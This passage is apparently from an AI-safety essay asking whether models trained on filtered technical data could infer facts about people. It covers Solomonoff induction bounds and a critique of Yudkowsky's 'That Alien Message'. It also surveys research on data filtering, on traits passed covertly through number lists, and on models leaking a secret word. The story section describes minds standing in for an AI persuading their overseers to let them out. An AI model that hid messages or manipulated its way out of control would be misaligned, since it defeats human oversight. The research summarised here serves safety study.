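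The proof is short. The true process is one of those in the inferrer's mixture, with a weight of about 2^−K(μ). Whatever string x appears, M(x) is therefore at least 2^−K(μ) times the true probability μ(x), apart from a constant factor. Taking logarithms and averaging over strings of n symbols gives

$$2\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[(M_t-\mu_t)^2\right] \le \sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}_t\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{M(x_{1:n})}\right] \le K(\mu)\ln 2 + \text{constant}$$

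where KL_t is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the inferred probabilities at step t. The step on the left uses the fact that this divergence is never less than twice the squared error. The equality holds because the probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities at each step, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Since n doesn't appear on the right, the limit holds for a stream of any length.

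If the process involves no chance, a simpler form applies:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\left(1 - M(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right) \le K \ln 2 + \text{constant}$$

Each term is the probability that the inferrer did not assign to the correct symbol. If K is 12.5 million bits, the same as the estimate for an adult's knowledge of English, the total error is at most about 8.7 million. An inferrer that always guesses the likelier symbol makes at most about 12.5 million wrong guesses. Each wrong guess means that the correct symbol had a probability of one half or less, which uses up at least one of the K bits.

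This guarantee is weak for small files, because an inferrer could guess at random throughout a 1.5-megabyte file and still stay within the limit. For a terabyte of data, the same limit would mean almost perfect prediction.

Real files also contain noise that nobody could predict. Hutter proved that if a predictor that knows μ makes E_μ errors on average, the Solomonoff inferrer makes fewer than

$$E_\mu + H + \sqrt{2E_\mu H}$$

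where H is at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. Both predictors choose their guesses at random according to their probabilities. With K(μ) at 12.5 million bits and a billion unavoidable errors, the inferrer makes at most 14% more errors than the informed predictor. With a trillion, it makes at most 0.4% more.

Facts about people might affect only a few symbols in such a stream. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) considers streams in which only some symbols follow a computable pattern, such as every second symbol repeating the one before it. Earlier work showed that the inferrer's predictions of those symbols converge to the right answer, and the paper gives upper limits on the remaining error.

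Data the inferrer has already read can greatly reduce its future errors. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a stream that repeats a picture with a complexity of about a million bits. The original limit allows an error on the order of a million, but hardly any error remains once the inferrer has seen the picture. The limit on future error depends on K(μ | x), the length of the shortest program for μ that can use the earlier data x, plus the bits needed to state the length of x. An inferrer that has read a catalogue of all 7,000 human languages needs about 13 bits to identify which of them a new stream is in. With the bits needed to state the catalogue's length added, the limit falls from 8.7 million to a few dozen, plus a constant.

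### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem covers only the stream that the inferrer reads. An inferrer that reads 100 gigabytes of code without comments or names will become very good at predicting code. The theorem doesn't establish whether it will know the English word for love, because predicting the code never requires knowing that word.

The errors can also come at any time. If a long run of engineering files ends with a novel, the inferrer may predict the engineering files almost perfectly and make most of its mistakes on the novel. Individual predictions can be odd too. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that the inferrer gives a zero a higher probability after a million ones than after 982,093, though both probabilities are tiny. A million is a simpler number, so a program that changes its output at that point is shorter.

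The theorem also doesn't set a minimum on the data needed. Proving a minimum takes an argument like Fano's inequality. An inferrer may make far fewer errors than the limit allows, because a single mistake can use up many of the K bits. For example, giving the correct symbol a probability of one in a million uses up about 20.

The constant in the theorem depends on the choice of universal computer. If one computer can imitate another with a 100-kilobyte program, their values of K can differ by up to 800,000 bits. That difference is negligible for predicting a terabyte of files, but it exceeds the 553,809 bits needed to match English words to known concepts. A universal computer could even have an English dictionary built into its instructions. Its K for English would be small, so an inferrer based on it would assign English a high probability before seeing any data.

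Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for a short string, a suitable choice of computer can make any continuation look likely. They reply that the choice matters less as the data grow, and that background knowledge, perhaps even all of science, can reduce its effect further. That is a reasonable answer for someone who wants good predictions, but it is less helpful for a filtered corpus, because the background knowledge could contain the facts that the developer wants to hide. And if nothing in the corpus bears on a fact, more of the same data won't correct its initial odds, which depend on the choice of computer.

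The same reasoning limits comparisons with trained models. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives a limit on how many more bits Solomonoff induction needs to encode a whole stream than a given computable predictor does. The limit is the length of that predictor's program. If the program that trains and runs a language model from scratch takes up a megabyte, the ideal inferrer can fall behind the model by at most 8 million bits. That is a millionth of a terabyte, but if all 8 million bits were about people, they would amount to almost two thirds of the estimate for English.

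### The cost of locating our history

The laws of physics may be simple enough to describe in a short program, but knowing them would still leave open what happened under them. Their possible simplicity has led some people to expect that an ideal reasoner could derive almost everything else from them, including facts about humanity. Even if Yudkowsky is right that a few video frames of a falling apple could suggest a theory of gravity, that is an inference only about the laws.

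A simple set can contain complicated members. A few lines of code can print every string of 1,000 bits, but a program that prints only one of them usually needs about 1,000 bits. Fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program shorter than 990 bits, because there aren't enough short programs. In the same way, a short program might generate every history that the laws of physics allow, but a program for our own history also has to specify which one it is.

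In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009), Hutter argues that a theory of the whole universe should include the initial conditions, and that it may also have to locate the observer. Otherwise, someone could "explain" any observation by saying that everything happens somewhere. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) summarises his rule as minimising

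$$\text{length of the theory} + \text{length of the observer's location}$$

Picking out one cubic metre and one second in the observable universe takes only about 330 bits, since the universe has a volume of about 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres and is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. But a position is enough only if the history of the universe is already fixed. If chance events could have led to different languages on Earth, the inferrer must also find out how those events turned out.

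*Law without law* (2017) cites a theorem that links the two ways of counting these bits. For outcomes drawn from a computable probability distribution, the average Kolmogorov complexity equals the entropy, up to a constant that depends on the distribution. If the laws of physics leave a billion yes-or-no events undetermined, each with even odds, then describing the outcomes takes about a billion bits on average.

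It makes little difference whether the alternatives are real. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe, so a short program could generate all the branches without specifying any one of them. But an inferrer still has to find the right branch to identify the language its corpus comes from, and that requires the bits that the program left out.

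Most of these bits describe things unrelated to people, such as which atoms decayed or where each raindrop fell, and an inferrer can ignore them. It needs only the bits for the facts it wants to know. Suppose the laws of physics take 10,000 bits, which is a guess. At the 21 bits estimated for "water", the sounds of 1,000 words would take 21,000 bits, about twice as many. An adult's English would take 1,250 times as many bits as the laws.

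The corpus can supply some of these bits. Suppose an inferrer knows 40,000 concepts and the list of English words, and the corpus reveals the names of 1,000 of those concepts, all technical. That supplies about 15,300 of the 553,809 bits needed to match every concept to its word, leaving about 538,500. Physics can't supply the rest, because it allows histories with any of the remaining matchings.

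Bayes' rule shows what happens to the alternatives that remain. For two histories h₁ and h₂ and a corpus x,

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid x)}{P(h_2 \mid x)} = \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)} \times \frac{P(x \mid h_1)}{P(x \mid h_2)}$$

If both histories are equally likely to produce the corpus, the last fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. For example, people might say "love" in one history and "vole" for the same feeling in the other, while the filtered files are the same in both. If the programs that describe the two histories are equally long, the inferrer will always give them even odds. If the program for "vole" is ten bits shorter, the inferrer will favour "vole", the wrong history, by 1,024 to 1, and further thought will not change this.

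A preference for simplicity, which answers the no-free-lunch theorems for laws and regular patterns, is therefore no help with arbitrary customs.

A strong objection to applying this argument to real corpora is that two different human histories would hardly ever produce files with exactly equal probabilities. People who used a different word might abbreviate it differently, sort it elsewhere in a list or avoid a variable name that resembled it. An ideal inferrer could use differences far too small for anyone to measure. Even if each file supplied only a billionth of a nat of evidence, public archives may hold enough code to settle a yes-or-no question.

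So the argument proves that a perfect filter works, but not that an actual filter leaves too little for an ideal inferrer to use. To use the faint traces that remain, however, the inferrer would have to calculate how a small change in human history affects the probability of each file, which is far beyond any real computer.

### From the ideal inferrer to real systems

A program can approach M(x) from below by running more programs for longer, but it can never be sure how close it is, because a short program that has printed nothing so far may still print x later. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a critical survey, questions how universal the method is. After rescaling, the prior is no longer in the class of processes it averages over. A computer can calculate the rescaled prior only in the limit, and the survey asks why the inferrer shouldn't average over every process that can be calculated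 in the limit.

Restricting the method to programs that finish in a reasonable time doesn't make it practical either. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, explain that very general learning problems are intractable if common assumptions in cryptography are true. For example, suppose a 10,000-bit cipher program uses a secret 128-bit key to produce a stream that looks random. An ideal inferrer would make at most about 10,000 wrong guesses before it could predict the stream, but a real one might have to try up to 2¹²⁸ keys. Goldberg and colleagues add that narrower learning tasks are more likely to have efficient solutions, so learning about people from code may not be one of the hard cases.

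A trained model might still come close to the ideal on average. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, examined what this would guarantee. They build on work by Grau-Moya and colleagues, who treated language model training as a way of learning a prior. If training sequences come from many processes, the predictor with the lowest possible loss is a mixture of those processes, weighted by how often each occurs. If the weights are 2^−K, this is Solomonoff's mixture.

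Suppose a trained predictor's total loss on sequences from the mixture is at most η bits higher than the ideal predictor's. Li and Teng proved that its total squared error on a particular process μ is then, up to a constant factor, at most

$$K(\mu) + \eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$$

The first term is the ideal inferrer's limit. The second grows exponentially with complexity, and they proved it can't be avoided. For any η above zero, there are infinitely many processes on which some predictor that meets the condition performs this badly.

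The construction puts the mistakes where they add little to the average loss. It uses a process that always produces the same stream, and an opening section of this stream that has a very small probability q under the mixture. The bad predictor matches the ideal one everywhere except after this opening, where it gives each of the next N symbols even odds. Each spoiled prediction adds at most one bit of loss and is reached with probability at most q, so together they add at most qN bits to the average loss. N can therefore be as large as η/q. On the chosen stream, the predictor reaches all N spoiled predictions, and each adds ½ to the squared error (counting both symbols).

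If q is 2⁻³⁰ and η is a thousandth of a bit, N is about 1.07 million and the extra squared error is about 537,000. If the process's own weight is also about 2⁻³⁰, the ideal predictor's total error is at most about 21. For a process with a complexity of 12.5 million bits, the second term in the formula has about 3.8 million digits, so there is no useful guarantee.

This is a worst case. Averaged over all processes, weighted as in training, the extra squared error is at most η ln 2, which is less than a thousandth in the example. Changing the universal computer can weaken the average guarantee too, by multiplying the effect of η by up to 4^c, where c is the number of bits by which the two computers' complexities can differ. For c = 100, that factor is about 10⁶⁰. The result is very recent, and Li and Teng say they drafted the proofs with AI tools, then checked and revised them. The construction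 with the rare opening is simple enough to verify by hand.

A model trained on technical files could therefore have a nearly perfect average loss and still predict human behaviour very badly, so a low loss on code wouldn't show that it had extracted what the files contain about people. This is mildly encouraging for developers who want the model to stay ignorant about people. But the theorem only shows that such a failure is possible, and a model with an equally good average loss might have learned much more. Developers would have to test its predictions about people separately to find out. Li and Teng similarly suggest limiting the loss in each category of task during training, instead of relying on the average.

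The ignorance might also be easy to undo. Li and Teng extended their analysis to a family of processes that makes up a fraction λ of the training mixture. The average extra error on this family, compared with an ideal predictor for the family alone, is at most

$$\ln 2\left(\sqrt{\log_2 \tfrac{1}{\lambda}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{\eta}{\lambda}}\right)^2$$

Suppose streams about people make up a billionth of the mixture and η is again a thousandth of a bit. The limit is then about 700,000. If developers fine-tune the model on a mixture in which 1% of the streams are about people, and the model comes equally close to the best possible loss on that mixture, the limit falls to about 6.

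## The claim that a few video frames would suffice

The best-known argument that a powerful reasoner would need very little data is a short story. In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, describes an Earth where one person in a thousand is an Einstein, instead of one in a million. One night, stars begin to change brightness, one every 1.005 seconds. Each becomes 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, so each change supplies at most one bit. The changes are a message from slow-witted aliens, who stand for us, and the people who decode it stand for an AI.

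### The story in bits

The bits come in groups of 32, and neighbouring groups are similar. The first two differ in only 7 places. After 16,384 bits, or about four and a half hours, the whole pattern starts to repeat with small changes, which suggests the rows of a picture. The stars stop flickering after 256 rows of 512 groups:

$$32 \times 512 \times 256 = 4{,}194{,}304 \text{ bits}$$

This takes 49 days. The grid contains less information than its size suggests, because each group partly predicts the next. If every bit had a 7 in 32 chance of differing from its counterpart in the previous group, a group would carry about 24 bits of information instead of 32, and the whole grid would carry about 3.2 million.

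Ten years later, two theories remain. One is that the grid is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. To check that nobody has merely fitted a theory to the data, the scientists show gifted students the first 32 rows and test how well the students' models predict the other 224.

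Then a second grid arrives. It fits small movements in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like the next step predicted by any of the leading automaton models. The third grid, which arrives ten years later, shows how the movements accelerate and leads to a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as predicted. The physics therefore comes from three grids, or 12.6 million bits, which is coincidentally almost the same as the estimate for an adult's English.

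### The claim and the limits Yudkowsky accepts

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. He means only that the theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps ranked below Newton's mechanics. He adds that the superintelligence might guess the theory from a single frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

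He accepts three limits on what anyone can learn from data. A redundant message can't convey more than its compressed version. A bit conveys nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation across the worlds the inferrer considers possible. And one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that every hypothesis predicts the next bit with certainty, and that hypotheses with a total probability of *p* predict a 1. A 1 then eliminates 1 − *p* of the probability and a 0 eliminates *p*, so the average is

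$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If *p* is 0.9, the next bit eliminates 18% on average, although a surprising 0 would eliminate 90%.

Yudkowsky argues that these limits are extremely loose. Three uncompressed webcam frames of 640 × 480 pixels contain 22 million bits, while one participant in a later debate guessed that general relativity takes less than a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, to specify. The amount of data is therefore not an obstacle, but under the rule about correlation, only bits that depend on the law of gravity can help identify it.

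### What a webcam can measure

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined this claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). There, titotal addresses a stronger claim, that a superintelligence would rank Newton's law of gravity near the top of its list of hypotheses after three frames, and would consider general relativity fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of grass. titotal acknowledges that Yudkowsky may have meant only that it would invent the equations, but argues that what matters is whether it could use what it learned.

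The frames would reveal something. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its centre move further across the picture than marks near its edge, and some disappear on one side while others appear on the opposite side. This suggests that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame shows that its speed is changing. At 30 frames per second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen 2.2 centimetres by the third, or 22 pixels if each pixel covers a millimetre. But three positions give only one value for the acceleration, so checking whether the acceleration is constant takes a fourth frame. Each frame after that adds less information than the one before.

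None of this shows that masses attract each other. titotal considers two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart. The force between them is

$$F = \frac{G m^2}{r^2} = \frac{6.67 \times 10^{-11} \times 0.1^2}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-12} \text{ newtons}$$

Dividing the gravitational force between the apples by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (titotal gives about a tenth of this, apparently by leaving out the division, but the correction doesn't change the conclusion.) In ten seconds, each apple would move 1.3 nanometres, and in empty space they would take just over a day to collide. By the third frame, they would have moved less than a ten-billionth of a pixel. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple about 7 billion times as hard as the other apple's gravity pulls on it. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of force in the 18th century,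 but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

Two apples falling side by side on video do not visibly approach each other. titotal counts this as evidence against Newton's law of gravity. It does rule out versions of the law with a much stronger force, but the real law also predicts no visible approach.

Theories other than Newton's also fit the video. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a fixed force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple and millions of times further away than anything in the picture. titotal argues that Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, favours the other theories.

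That order is probably right, but the gap looks larger than it is because of the planet's size, and a large number can have a short description. If an inferrer gives equal weight to every power of ten up to 10⁵⁰, specifying the right one takes only 5.7 bits. The spaceship is also an odd alternative to general relativity, because Einstein built the theory from the idea that nobody in a closed cabin can tell gravity from acceleration.

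Even if masses attract each other, the force might weaken with the cube of the distance instead of the square. Gravity weakens by only 3 parts in 10 million over a metre of height, which no webcam could detect. One commenter answered that the square is the natural choice in three dimensions, because a force that spreads out evenly covers a sphere whose area grows with the square of its radius. The physicist agreed that this made the square worth considering, but replied that three frames don't show gravity varying with distance.

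Telling Einstein's theory of gravity from Newton's is harder still. The classic evidence came from telescopes. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds more per century than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives 38, an early estimate), and the sun bends starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree. For a falling apple, the two theories differ by roughly one part in a billion, which by the third frame amounts to less than the width of an atom.

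A picture of a blade of grass doesn't help much either. titotal points out that it doesn't show the blade's mass, its density or what holds it up. If gravity and the blade's stiffness both doubled, the blade would bend into the same shape, so a still picture can't determine either one separately.

Finally, titotal revealed that the two pictures illustrating the article were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither theory of gravity. A superintelligence that deduced general relativity from these pictures would have been wrong about the world they showed. It would also have to consider that its own world might be a simulation, whose designers would have little reason to include anything more complicated than a constant downward acceleration.

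### Considering a hypothesis and establishing it

The best reply in the discussion that followed was that ordinary falling objects fit Newton's and Einstein's theories equally well. General relativity gives almost the same predictions as Newton's law when gravity is weak, so watching an apple fall gives no reason to prefer either. As with "love" and "vole", the evidence leaves the prior odds unchanged, and those odds depend on how many more bits one theory takes to specify than the other.

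Nobody in the discussion calculated that difference. The physicist thought Newton's theory was clearly simpler because it takes fewer symbols and less code. The commenter objected that this confuses a short description with a fast calculation. Einstein's equations are hard to solve but short, at least for someone who already knows the geometry of curved spaces. The physicist answered that they seem natural only to someone who also knows what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism. The commenter agreed that this knowledge makes a difference and declined to defend the claim about three frames.

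Others argued that the apple is evidence against purely Newtonian physics, which might not support the chemistry that apples and cameras depend on. An inferrer that could work out which laws lead to living things would therefore favour richer physics. The physicist replied that a computer-generated apple needs no chemistry, though something still has to build the computer. A full explanation of the video would also have to describe the planet, the apple and the camera, which probably takes many more bits than describing the laws.

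These measurements refute the stronger claim by showing that three frames can't establish Newton's law of gravity, let alone show that Einstein's is better. They don't refute what Yudkowsky wrote, because a reasoner can consider a hypothesis that no evidence favours. The objections about simpler theories and simulations come closer to refuting it, because they could mean that general relativity ranks so far below other hypotheses that a reasoner with limited time would never reach it.

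But we can infer little from the weaker claim about how much data a reasoner needs. Solomonoff's prior gives some weight to every computable theory, so an ideal inferrer would already be considering general relativity, or a close computable approximation, before it saw the first frame. A real system would have to search for the theory. Yudkowsky's best argument here is that Bernhard Riemann invented the geometry before Einstein needed it. This makes it plausible that a much better mathematician would think of general relativity early, though the idea would come from mathematics rather than from the video of the apple.

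### From physics to psychology

The story continues over millennia. After many frames, people can see creatures moving objects with their tentacles and making signs, apparently to teach the word "rock". They conclude the aliens aren't very bright, start guessing at their psychology and plan how to persuade them to let humanity out of what seems to be a simulation.

At one frame every ten years, the amounts of data are very different:

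| What people work out | Time from first frame | Frames | Bits received |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Objects in five dimensions | Under 10 years | 1 | 4.2 million |
| Most of the physics | 20 years | 3 | 12.6 million |
| First guesses about the aliens' minds | At least 2,000 years | At least 200 | At least 840 million |
| Plans to persuade them, before the first reply | About a million years | 100,000 | 420 billion |

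The first guesses about psychology thus come after at least 67 times as much data as the physics took, and over 33,000 times as much has arrived by the time anyone can use the plans. Most of these raw bits are redundant, so the ratios don't measure how much information psychology requires. But even in a story about how little data a reasoner needs, knowledge of minds comes from watching behaviour for a very long time. People then learn more in conversation. They study the aliens and talk them into granting internet access in half an hour of alien time, which is about 3.5 million years on Earth at the story's rate.

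Yudkowsky also treats the two kinds of knowledge differently. The physicists make predictions, and new grids confirm them. The evolutionary psychologists decide that the aliens probably evolved asexually, because that seems the likeliest way for such unintelligent creatures to build a civilisation, but the story never tests this. Yudkowsky also simply decides that the plan to persuade the aliens works, writing that it isn't difficult because they aren't very bright.

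In a 2024 video version that Yudkowsky reviewed, Arthur Frost fills the gap slightly by having people form "thousands of hypotheses" about the aliens' minds and refine them over many lifetimes. But thousands of hypotheses are few and, as with the catalogue of languages, the right one would already have to be among them. A commenter on Frost's version called it ridiculous to infer how five-dimensional creatures reproduce from a video of them touching a rock, since far too many kinds of creature could do that.

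Readers of *That Alien Message* had already argued about this in 2008. Nick doubted that a video of a falling rock could reveal human psychology, because many different species could have filmed it. Marcello listed what the video might show, including the strength of gravity, the density of the air, the composition of the rock and the colours the camera records. Nick replied that these facts narrow the possibilities somewhat but still fit a wide range of minds, so they don't show how to manipulate the minds behind the video.

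Nick made the stronger argument in this exchange. Some items on the list are also hard to measure. Over a one-metre drop, ordinary air resistance would leave titotal's apple about 4 millimetres behind an apple falling in a vacuum, which a webcam might detect. But by the third frame, the lag would be only 2 micrometres. Even if the video established ten facts of 5 bits each, which is a generous assumption, it would provide 50 bits, mostly about the planet.

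The aliens in the story also wanted people to understand them. In 2022, *Contest: An Alien Message* invited readers to decode an unexplained binary file, and they did so within two days. One participant was disappointed that the encoding was trivial, a list of ordinary decimal numbers in a standard computer format. The same participant noted that both this file and the message in the story were sent to be decoded. The participants also knew a lot about how people store numbers.

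Engineers, by contrast, write technical files for colleagues who already share their language, so nothing in a technical corpus explains words such as "afraid" or "ashamed" the way the aliens' lesson explains "rock".

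## Testing what trained models infer from filtered data

A developer who filters a corpus can train a model on the remaining files and test what it has inferred about humanity. Readers of Yudkowsky's story could only argue about what a video would reveal to a superintelligence, because none exists to test.

### Two models and one missing clue

Suppose the developer wants to find out whether technical files reveal human body temperature. They start by deleting every direct statement of it, such as a default value in medical software. They suspect that thermometers covering only 35 to 42 °C still give it away, so they make a second copy of the corpus and delete the thermometers from that one. They train a model on each copy, then measure how likely each model considers eight possible bands, from 15–20 °C to 50–55 °C. The model that never saw the thermometers is the control. If it gives the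 right band a probability of 0.125 and the other model gives it 0.5, the thermometers have supplied

$$\log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.125} = 2 \text{ bits}$$

The same test works for any other suspected trace, such as the height of stairs or the numbers in JPEG tables.

The two models should be alike in every other way, including their design and starting parameters. Deleting the thermometers also makes the control's corpus smaller, so the developer should delete an equal amount of unrelated material from the other model's corpus. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a similar check, which removed text at random to test whether the amount of data explained the results. A third model, trained on the unfiltered corpus, shows whether the probe works. If even that model can't pick the right band, the other two models' failure to do so can't be attributed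 to the filtering.

Deleting every direct statement is hard. *LMEnt* (2025) describes an index of English Wikipedia that finds each passage mentioning a given person or thing, including passages that use only a pronoun. Technical files have no such index. For *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), researchers replaced the names in a model's training text, but their software missed 10 to 13% of the mentions, and some descriptions identify a person without any name. Filters can also be hard to reproduce. Researchers rebuilt a set of grammar filters for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), and their filter for passive sentences marked 4.30% of the corpus, compared with 2.67% for the original.

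A model trained without English can't answer a question in English, and teaching it to answer questions would give it new information about people. The developer can instead compare how likely it considers different statements. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) explains how this works in BEAR, a test of factual knowledge. The researcher writes one statement for each possible answer and calculates ℓ, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole statement. The probability of answer *i* is then

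$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

For a model trained only on code, the statements could be lines of code that differ in a single number.

### Scoring many facts

One fact isn't enough, because a model can be right by luck. The following probabilities are invented:

| Fact | Control's probability for the truth | Test model's probability for the truth | Gain in bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
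| Body temperature, out of eight bands | 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Side of the road in one country | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| Fingers on one hand, from one to ten | 0.1 | 0.05 | −1 |
| Average | | | 0.42 |

The last fact has a negative score because something in the files misled the model, perhaps the habit of grouping bits in eights. Leaving out such failures would make the traces look more informative than they are.

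The average gain is related to the mutual information between the fact V and the traces C. If the control's probabilities p are the best possible without the traces, and q is what the test model makes of them, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{q(V \mid C)}{p(V)}\right] = I(V;C) - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}]$$

Here KL is the divergence, in bits, between an ideal inferrer's probabilities and the test model's. It is never negative, so the average gain can't exceed the information in the traces and is usually smaller. With a poor control, however, the measured gain can exceed this limit. If the control gave the right temperature band a probability of only 0.01, the same test model would seem to have gained 5.6 bits.

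A model can also answer some multiple-choice questions correctly without knowing the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a public set of four-way questions on biology related to bioweapons, and found that always picking the longest answer was right 46% of the time. By Fano's inequality, that accuracy requires at least 0.15 bits of information about the answer per question, none of which comes from knowing biology. The researchers dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version that never shows the model the choices side by side.

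### Models that had already read about people

Most experiments on inferring withheld facts start with a model trained on web text. In the best-known one, *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five hidden places, including Paris and Tokyo, which were given names like "City 50337". They used about 5,000 examples for each hidden place and added noise to the distances. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked which city a number stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time. It also assigned a 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

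Guessing among the five cities would be right 20% of the time, so 56% is a gain of about 1.5 bits out of a possible 2.3 (averaging the logarithms properly gives somewhat less). An ideal reasoner would need far fewer examples, since three exact distances are usually enough to fix a point on a globe. But GPT-3.5 had already learned where the known cities were, that Paris exists and what people eat there. The experiment therefore shows that a model can pick out a hypothesis it has already learned, but not that it can infer that cities exist.

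Another of their tasks shows why it is better to look at the probabilities a model assigns than to mark its answers right or wrong. They trained each model on tosses of a coin that lands heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The models often chose the wrong bias when asked, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave 80% a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could tell from these probabilities which coin a model was trained on.

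Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave both models, and both are now old. Later experiments found broader effects from narrow data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds made it behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century. The bird names contain almost nothing about that period, but they were enough because the model had already been trained on text about it.

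### Traits hidden in numbers

Information can also pass through data that look meaningless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. The effect also appeared with code, but mainly when the teacher and student had started from the same weights.

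This is less mysterious given that singling out one animal from twenty takes only 4.3 bits, which thousands of lists of three-digit numbers can easily hold. The student had also learned what a cat was before training on the numbers. Without that knowledge, it would have needed many more bits, and nothing suggests that the numbers contained them.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. The student picked up the preference for an animal only when the add-on was a suitable size, which differed between animals, and didn't pick it up when the researchers trained all the parameters. They studied only models with public weights, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

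A developer who trains a new model from scratch on files that other models wrote therefore has little reason to worry about this channel, since the models don't share starting weights. Information is more likely to leak through ordinary writing. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave five leading models a secret word and asked them to write a story without revealing it. The word never appeared, but a second model could tell which of two possibilities was the secret up to 79% of the time, which requires at least 0.26 bits of information about the secret. When the writers received stronger instructions to hide the word, they avoided its subject so thoroughly that the guesser did worse than chance. This avoidance also reveals information, because someone who noticed the pattern could reverse every guess.

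Again, these models had been trained on a lot of text about people, and a guesser that had never encountered the word's meaning couldn't have recognised its theme.

### Models trained from scratch on filtered text

A model trained from random parameters is a better test, because all its information comes from its corpus and design. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. On tests that required judging each answer separately, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology. After further training on up to 300 million tokens about that subject, they still performed much worse on it than models with other safeguards.

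Once the researchers put a relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models could answer most questions about it, because they had still learned reading comprehension and ordinary biology. The filter was meant to remove only one narrow subject, and it left in most of what the web contains about people. The study didn't test whether the models could infer the missing facts from the remaining data.

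Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, came closer to the twin-model test. They trained one model on a full corpus. For each fact it had learned that links two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, they deleted every sentence that contained both names. If either name had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also deleted the sentences that contained that name without the other. They then trained a second model, with the same starting parameters, on what was left.

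| Corpus | Facts tested | Known by full model | Known by filtered model | Lost through filtering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Public-domain and openly licensed text | 601 | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 facts |
| English Wikipedia | 3,221 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 facts |

A fact counted as known only if the model ranked the right answer first in three different wordings. Guessing would achieve this for at most about one fact in a thousand. The full model knew about 113 of the first set, so the filtered model kept more than half of them. On Wikipedia it kept about 60%. It also gained some facts, because deleting "Warsaw" removed a competing wrong answer to questions about other capitals.

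Some of the surviving knowledge may come from sentences that the filter missed, such as those with unusual spellings, and some probably comes from good guesses. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) attributed similar results to the model's general expectations about answers and to related facts. For example, someone who sees a Polish name can guess where the person was born. The experiment can't separate these causes because it has no control that also lacks the indirect clues. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer* also reports that deleting sentences with both names doesn't guarantee that a fact is gone, and that a stricter removal based on the fact's subject worked better.

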